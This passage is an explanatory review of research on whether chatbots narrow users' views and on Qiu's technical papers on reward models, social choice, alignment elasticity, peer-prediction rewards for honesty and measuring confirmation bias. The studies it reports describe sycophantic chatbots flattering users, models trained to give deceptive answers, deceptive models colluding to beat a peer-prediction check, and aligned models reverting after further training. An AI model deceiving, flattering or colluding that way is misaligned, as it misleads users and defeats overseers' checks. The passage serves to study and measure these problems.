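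The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. The team uses a regression kink design to look for a sudden change in the slope of a trend. If diversity had been rising by 0.02 a month before a switch and rose by only 0.01 a month afterwards, the line would bend downward on that date. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, should not bend it so abruptly. On the main measure, the trend bent significantly downward at all three switches in the data. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, most of the other measures showed no significant change, and the estimated change in one was upward.

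The lay summary of *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes "noticeable and sustained drops" in diversity right after new model versions appeared. The paper itself makes a weaker claim, calling the results early-stage evidence. A trend's slope can also decrease without diversity falling. Value-laden diversity with GPT-3.5-turbo rose over the whole period, even though the slope decreased at both of that model's updates.

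A further analysis follows the heaviest 1% of users and tests whether each person's diversity fell after updates, controlling for date, language, conversation length and other factors. All six estimates are negative, but only two are significant, and neither would remain so after a strict correction for running six tests. The estimate for the main measure has p = .07 and is based on 181 people. Because the six estimates come from overlapping data, their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

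Updates also change many things at once. A new version may refuse more requests or become better at programming, and either could change what people type without affecting their beliefs. The hypothesis is that the newer model narrows people's thinking because it learned from more recent human opinion, but the dates of the updates alone can't show that this caused the drops. The team says it isn't yet certain why the drops occur. It proposes randomized experiments, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, and thinks AI companies are best placed to run large ones.

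The WildChat sample is another weakness. The team describes it as free of self-selection bias, but *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a later study of the same logs, says the users opted in through Hugging Face, a site used mainly by AI developers. In its own appendix, the team gives self-selection as a likely reason why diversity rises with use among light users and falls among heavy ones. In an earlier workshop abstract for *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, the team wrote that signs of diversity loss in ChatGPT data had prompted the study. If those signs came from WildChat, the team tested the hypothesis on the same data that suggested it.

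### Whether chatbots narrow people's views

The hypothesis combines two effects that could work against each other. A chatbot that agrees with each user would entrench their differing opinions, while one that gives everyone the same answer would make their opinions more alike, if necessary by changing their minds. The team's comparison with an echo chamber suggests the first effect, but its theorem and simulation are about the second.

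Some evidence suggests that chatbots confirm what people already think. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, reported in the newsletter article *Designed to Agree*, AI conversations were nearly three times less likely than social media to make users doubt their beliefs. The survey relied on self-report, and people may not notice when their views shift. In an experiment for *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule and tend to test only examples that fit their first guess. The economists Conlon and Schwardmann cite the result as evidence that AI use may worsen this habit.

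But the economists' own experiment suggests the opposite. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot flattered them and offered 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, these discussions brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82% expected the choices to move further apart.

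That result is strong evidence against the echo-chamber version of the hypothesis, at least for single decisions. It fits the other version better, since people did converge. But the chatbot also made participants more accurate on questions with a correct answer, so some of the convergence probably came from learning. *Just the Facts* (2026) also shows experimentally that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, although a chatbot is unlikely to argue against an error that its developers and users share.

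Conversations between people may follow a different pattern. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) links language models to wider ideological divisions online but milder feelings between the two sides. Its proposed explanation is that people mostly discuss politics with those who already agree with them, and AI-assisted replies reinforce the shared view. If that is right, the social setting matters as much as the model, and the theorem omits an important part of that setting because the users in its network never talk to one another.

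When chatbots do bring people together, they seem to draw them towards moderate views. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested the most widely used chatbots for the *Financial Times* and found that all of them nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. The simulated users in Qiu's study went to the extremes, which is another reason to suspect the prompts. Moderation doesn't rule out lock-in, though, since the moderate position on slavery in 1700 was not abolition.

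Chatbots also seem to expose people to much less varied knowledge than a basic web search does, according to a study led by the University of Copenhagen and described in its *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026), apparently about the same study, puts the gap at nearly 19% for the most varied of 27 systems. But it adds that the range of answers has grown over three years. If the feedback loop dominated, that range should have narrowed with successive models.

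Writing shows a similar pattern. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that language models reinforce dominant ways of writing and reasoning, and warn that the effect will grow as more people rely on the same models. A later analysis of more than 880,000 texts, summarized in Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), found that stylistic variety fell sharply when ChatGPT arrived and kept declining as use increased, though the overall meaning of the texts did not change. So the best large-scale evidence of homogenization so far concerns how people write rather than what they believe, which is Qiu's worry.

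The finding closest to that worry comes from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), which reports that six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when the question presented it as already in place, but only about 34% of the time when the same trade-off appeared as a new proposal. Their advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias. A preference for whatever policies a society already has could slow reform even without a feedback loop. These figures don't measure how the answers affect readers, but Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes research in which chatbot answers about history shifted people's opinions without anyone intending it.

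## Studies of preference training, collective choice and truth-seeking

Preference training relies on a limited number of judgments from a limited number of people. Developers also need its effects to last and the model to answer honestly. Qiu's more technical papers, most of them co-written, examine these problems. Of the works below, the one on confirmation bias explicitly connects its subject to lock-in.

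### How the shape of the data affects a reward model

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it must generalize from the pairs that people did compare. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025), a project Qiu led, studies whether the way developers generate those pairs affects how well the model generalizes.

They picture all possible answers as points in a network. Some links come from human comparisons, and others join answers that the pretrained model already treats as similar. The reward model can compare a new pair of answers by following links from one to the other. In the paper's example, a person rates "Python is best language ever" 10 points above the same claim about Java, and the Java claim 5 points above one about C. The Python claim should then score about 15 points above the C claim. Each step adds uncertainty, so in a good dataset, the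 average pair of answers is linked by a path with little uncertainty.

Developers usually have a model write each answer independently, a structure the team calls a chain. In a tree, answers share an opening and then diverge. For example, two smoothie recipes might have the same ingredients but different instructions, so the person comparing them judges only the instructions.

The theory favors trees when the task is varied and the links between similar answers are uncertain. With n comparisons, the bound on average uncertainty is then lower for trees by a factor of

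(log n)^(1−α) / log log n,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how quickly answers become alike as one sorts them into smaller groups. For 20,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, the factor is about 1.4 when α is 0.5 and approaches 4.3 as α approaches 0. Chains do better on varied tasks if the links between similar answers have almost no uncertainty, and on less varied tasks the bounds are equal. All of these are upper bounds, so a lower bound for trees doesn't prove that their uncertainty is actually lower.

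The experiments are better evidence for the theory than the bounds are. The team trained models of about 7 billion parameters on three tasks, with about 20,000 comparisons for each kind of dataset. Models trained with tree data beat those trained with chain data 74% of the time in conversation, 63% in school mathematics and 58% in summarizing dialogues, an average of 65%. Accuracy in mathematics was 36% before preference training and rose to 51% with tree data, 43% with chain data and 41% with DPO. Annotators would also have about a fifth less text to read if they skipped the shared openings.

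GPT-4 replaced the human annotators and also judged which answers won, so the win rates for conversation and summaries partly measure agreement with GPT-4. The mathematics scores avoid this problem because the questions have known answers. But the team also used more randomness near the start of answers when generating trees, while keeping it constant for chains, so some of the gain could come from more varied answers and not from the tree structure.

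### Deciding for a population from a sample

Even a perfect reward model would reflect only the preferences of the people who compared the answers. In his sole-authored paper *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) asks when decisions based on a sample of people also suit everyone else. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and Qiu applies it to juries, legislatures, company boards and language models.

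Each data point is one random person's preference on one random issue, with important issues more likely to come up. A method uses these data to decide every issue at once, but only from feasible combinations of decisions, such as the behaviors a particular language model can learn.

For yes-or-no issues, Qiu gives a sample size that is large enough:

(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log 1/ε + log 1/δ).

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between how often a combination of decisions matches the sampled opinions and how often it matches the whole population's opinions, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and c is a constant. V, a measure of flexibility, is the largest number of issues on which the feasible combinations include every possible pattern of answers.

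The formula doesn't include population size, so a country of a billion people needs no larger a sample than a town. Halving the acceptable gap takes slightly more than four times as many opinions. A more flexible model also needs more opinions, because it can fit the quirks of the sample. Qiu compares this to election candidates who tailor their message to a few flagship issues, so voters must watch more debates to find out who really agrees with them. With a large enough sample, the combination that matches the most sampled opinions is within 2ε of the best possible.

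This is reassuring only if the raters are a random sample of the population. Hiring more raters from an unrepresentative group would only measure that group's views more precisely. The formula also concerns average agreement, so a 60% majority that votes together could win on every issue. Finally, V is enormous for a large neural network, and in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu and colleagues call most classical bounds too loose to be practical for such networks.

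A larger sample also can't settle conflicts within the population. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so majority opinion goes in a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always do all of the following:

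- follow unanimous preferences
- rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two
- avoid giving one person all the power

Qiu extends this result to samples. Anonymous sampling already rules out a dictator, but he also requires the method to settle on an answer as the sample grows, unless the population is evenly split. No method can meet this requirement and Arrow's other two conditions if every combination of rankings is feasible.

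Limits on what is feasible can remove the conflict. In Qiu's analysis, an arrow runs from option X to option Y if any feasible combination that ranks Y above X stays feasible when the two swap places. He proves that the impossibility holds whenever the arrows for some issue form a loop through at least three options. In his example, a jury ranks acquittal, community service and prison for a burglar who took $5,000, and refuses to punish him more harshly than one who took $50,000. The jury can always treat the first burglar more leniently but not always more harshly, so the arrows point one way and form no loop. The jury's ranking for an unrelated fraud defendant has no such restriction, so the impossibility applies there. Without a loop, a satisfactory method exists for at least some sets of feasible combinations, but it is not known whether one exists for all of them.

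Developers can therefore reduce sampling error by adding raters, but they still have to choose which of the conditions to relax. The paper doesn't recommend a choice, and it doesn't cover raters who answer strategically.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), which cites Qiu's framework as related work, shows that common training methods can violate even unanimity, the requirement that an answer every voter prefers gets the higher score. Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Luise Ge and colleagues had proved in 2024 that a simple linear reward model can violate unanimity, and Hollender and Kraiczy prove that some more flexible reward models can too. Disagreements between voters limit how large the differences in reward can be, and training gives priority to common comparisons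 and large differences, so it can reverse a small difference on which every voter agrees. For linear models, they restore unanimity under idealized assumptions by spreading the comparisons evenly, and they suggest designing datasets with this in mind.

### Whether alignment training lasts

A little further training, even on harmless data, can undo much of the effect of training a model to behave well. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) investigates why. The paper won a prize at ACL 2025. Qiu's biography credits him with leading it, though he is third of five authors who contributed equally, after Jiaming Ji and Kaile Wang.

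The team calls the effect elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to revert towards its pretraining behavior when trained further. It has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior. Rebound means that a model moved further by alignment training reverts faster when later training pushes the other way.

Their explanation relies on data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely words need only short codes. If a model of limited size has to compress a huge pretraining collection and a small alignment dataset together, it saves the most space by fitting the pretraining data well. The team proves that adding a small third dataset worsens compression of the alignment data faster than compression of the pretraining data, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times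 larger, compression of the alignment data would worsen about 10,000 times faster, up to a constant factor. The team compares the datasets to two connected springs, where the weaker one stretches more under the same force.

The proof treats the model as trained on all the data at once, whereas developers train models on one dataset after another. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and the team calls this assumption the main theoretical limitation.

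To test resistance, the team fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three successive versions from each run. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (going forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (going back). Going back gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. With Llama 2 7B on a dataset of general instructions, the loss was 0.167 going back from the third version to the first and 0.235 going forward. The smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The consistency is impressive, but the two directions use different texts. If later versions write less predictable answers, going forward would give a higher loss even without a pull towards pretraining.

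In the rebound experiments, the team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favorable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The higher starting point could explain the faster fall but not the lower final scores, so the final scores are the stronger evidence for rebound. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters were tested) and in models with more pretraining data (2 to 3 trillion tokens, or pieces of words). These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and the team hasn't tested elasticity over all of a model's training.

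The team worries most about models that anyone can download, because they would be much easier to misuse if their alignment were easy to reverse. Cleaning the pretraining data could help, but the team considers it expensive. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples, and identifies those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions as the most likely to make the model revert to its earlier behavior.

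### Rewarding honest answers

Preference training also depends on people being able to tell which answer is better, and a capable model may mislead them. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) propose a way to reward honesty without knowing the right answer. They adapt peer prediction, a method economists developed to get people to report honestly when nobody can check their answers.

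Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another model's answer. The second model's score is the natural logarithm of the later estimate divided by the earlier one. If its answer raises the estimate from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or about 1.4, and if its answer lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, the score is about −0.7. Honest and informative answers should help the expert more than deceptive or vague ones.

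Qiu and his co-authors prove that if all the models have the same background beliefs, none can gain by lying while the others are honest. If their beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately for a large and varied group. A model counts as honest if it reports its own answer, even if that answer is wrong.

In the main experiment, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. Although the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters, this restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

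Small experts worked especially well against deception. A model acting as a direct judge did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than 100-fold. The team attributes this to a weak expert's inability to solve the problem itself. It has to rely on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and gets a lower score. Direct judging can still be better when a capable judge is available. The correlation with correct answers was 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge and at most 0.19 for peer prediction.

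How well the method works also depends on the subject. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56). The method is also vulnerable to collusion. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once at least two of the models were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two models were deceptive, but results were mixed with three.

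### Measuring whether a model changes its mind

Truth-seeking, a model's ability to challenge its own learned beliefs through reasoning, is different from honesty. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a chatbot trained on church texts in 1543. The chatbot may be honest when it says that Copernicus is wrong because the Pope disagrees with him, but a truth-seeking chatbot would weigh the astronomical evidence.

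*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for confirmation bias, an obstacle to truth-seeking. Zhonghao He and Qiu contributed equally to the paper. Its method relies on the principle that rational people shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely but expects further thought to raise that to 80% should already think it is 80% likely.

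The team has another model rate the belief expressed at the start and end of a piece of reasoning. Over many questions, it fits the line

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.2, a model that starts at 90% on one question and 40% on another will, on average, move 10 percentage points further upward on the first than on the second. A positive score means the model tends to become more confident in the answer it initially favored.

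The team tested models on forecasting events, debates from Change My View and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. It found positive scores across many models, subjects and prompts. Where outcomes were known, higher scores went with less accurate conclusions. The team links this to lock-in and warns that the feedback loop between people and models could entrench false beliefs.

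The score cannot detect stubbornness in a model that never changes its mind, because there is no change to predict and the model scores zero, the same as a perfectly rational one. Wording could also produce a positive score, if a model hedges its beliefs at first and states them more firmly at the end. The score's link with accuracy suggests that it captures more than wording, at least on questions with known outcomes.

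### Seven ways to fail at truth-seeking

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* includes confirmation bias in a longer list of failures:

- hiding confusion about basic concepts behind technical detail
- avoiding offense at the expense of evidence
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias
- letting the user's opinion distort the model's reasoning
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- making claims too vague to test

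The post came out of Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows program, in which Qiu took part, and it uses the Martingale Score, but these connections alone don't establish that he wrote it. It is part of a series, *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, intended to find out what models lack to do good philosophy and theoretical alignment research.

The project found promising measures for six of the failures. For the first three, it used an AI judge whose ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.595. The post compares this with a figure of 5.8 for two panels of reviewers at a 2021 conference, which is evidently a slip, presumably for 0.58, since a correlation can't exceed 1. The measure of vagueness failed because it didn't correlate with rankings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Those rankings are a questionable standard, because users may vote for answers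 they like over answers that are true.

Training on one measure rarely improved performance on another. About half the time, performance on the other measure stayed the same or got worse. Across different prompts, accuracy in forecasting did not correlate with accuracy in judging academic papers. The post concludes that truth-seeking is a cluster of separate abilities, so developers will need several measures. The results could also mean that some measures are poor, and the post calls the study preliminary.

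The gains from one training method did carry over to other subjects and measures. It rewarded a model for mentioning considerations people had raised in their own answers, without penalizing it for adding new ones or reaching a different conclusion. The model became better at raising considerations but not clearly better at weighing them. Rewarding accurate forecasts improved judgment on forecasting questions, but worked poorly when applied after the first method.
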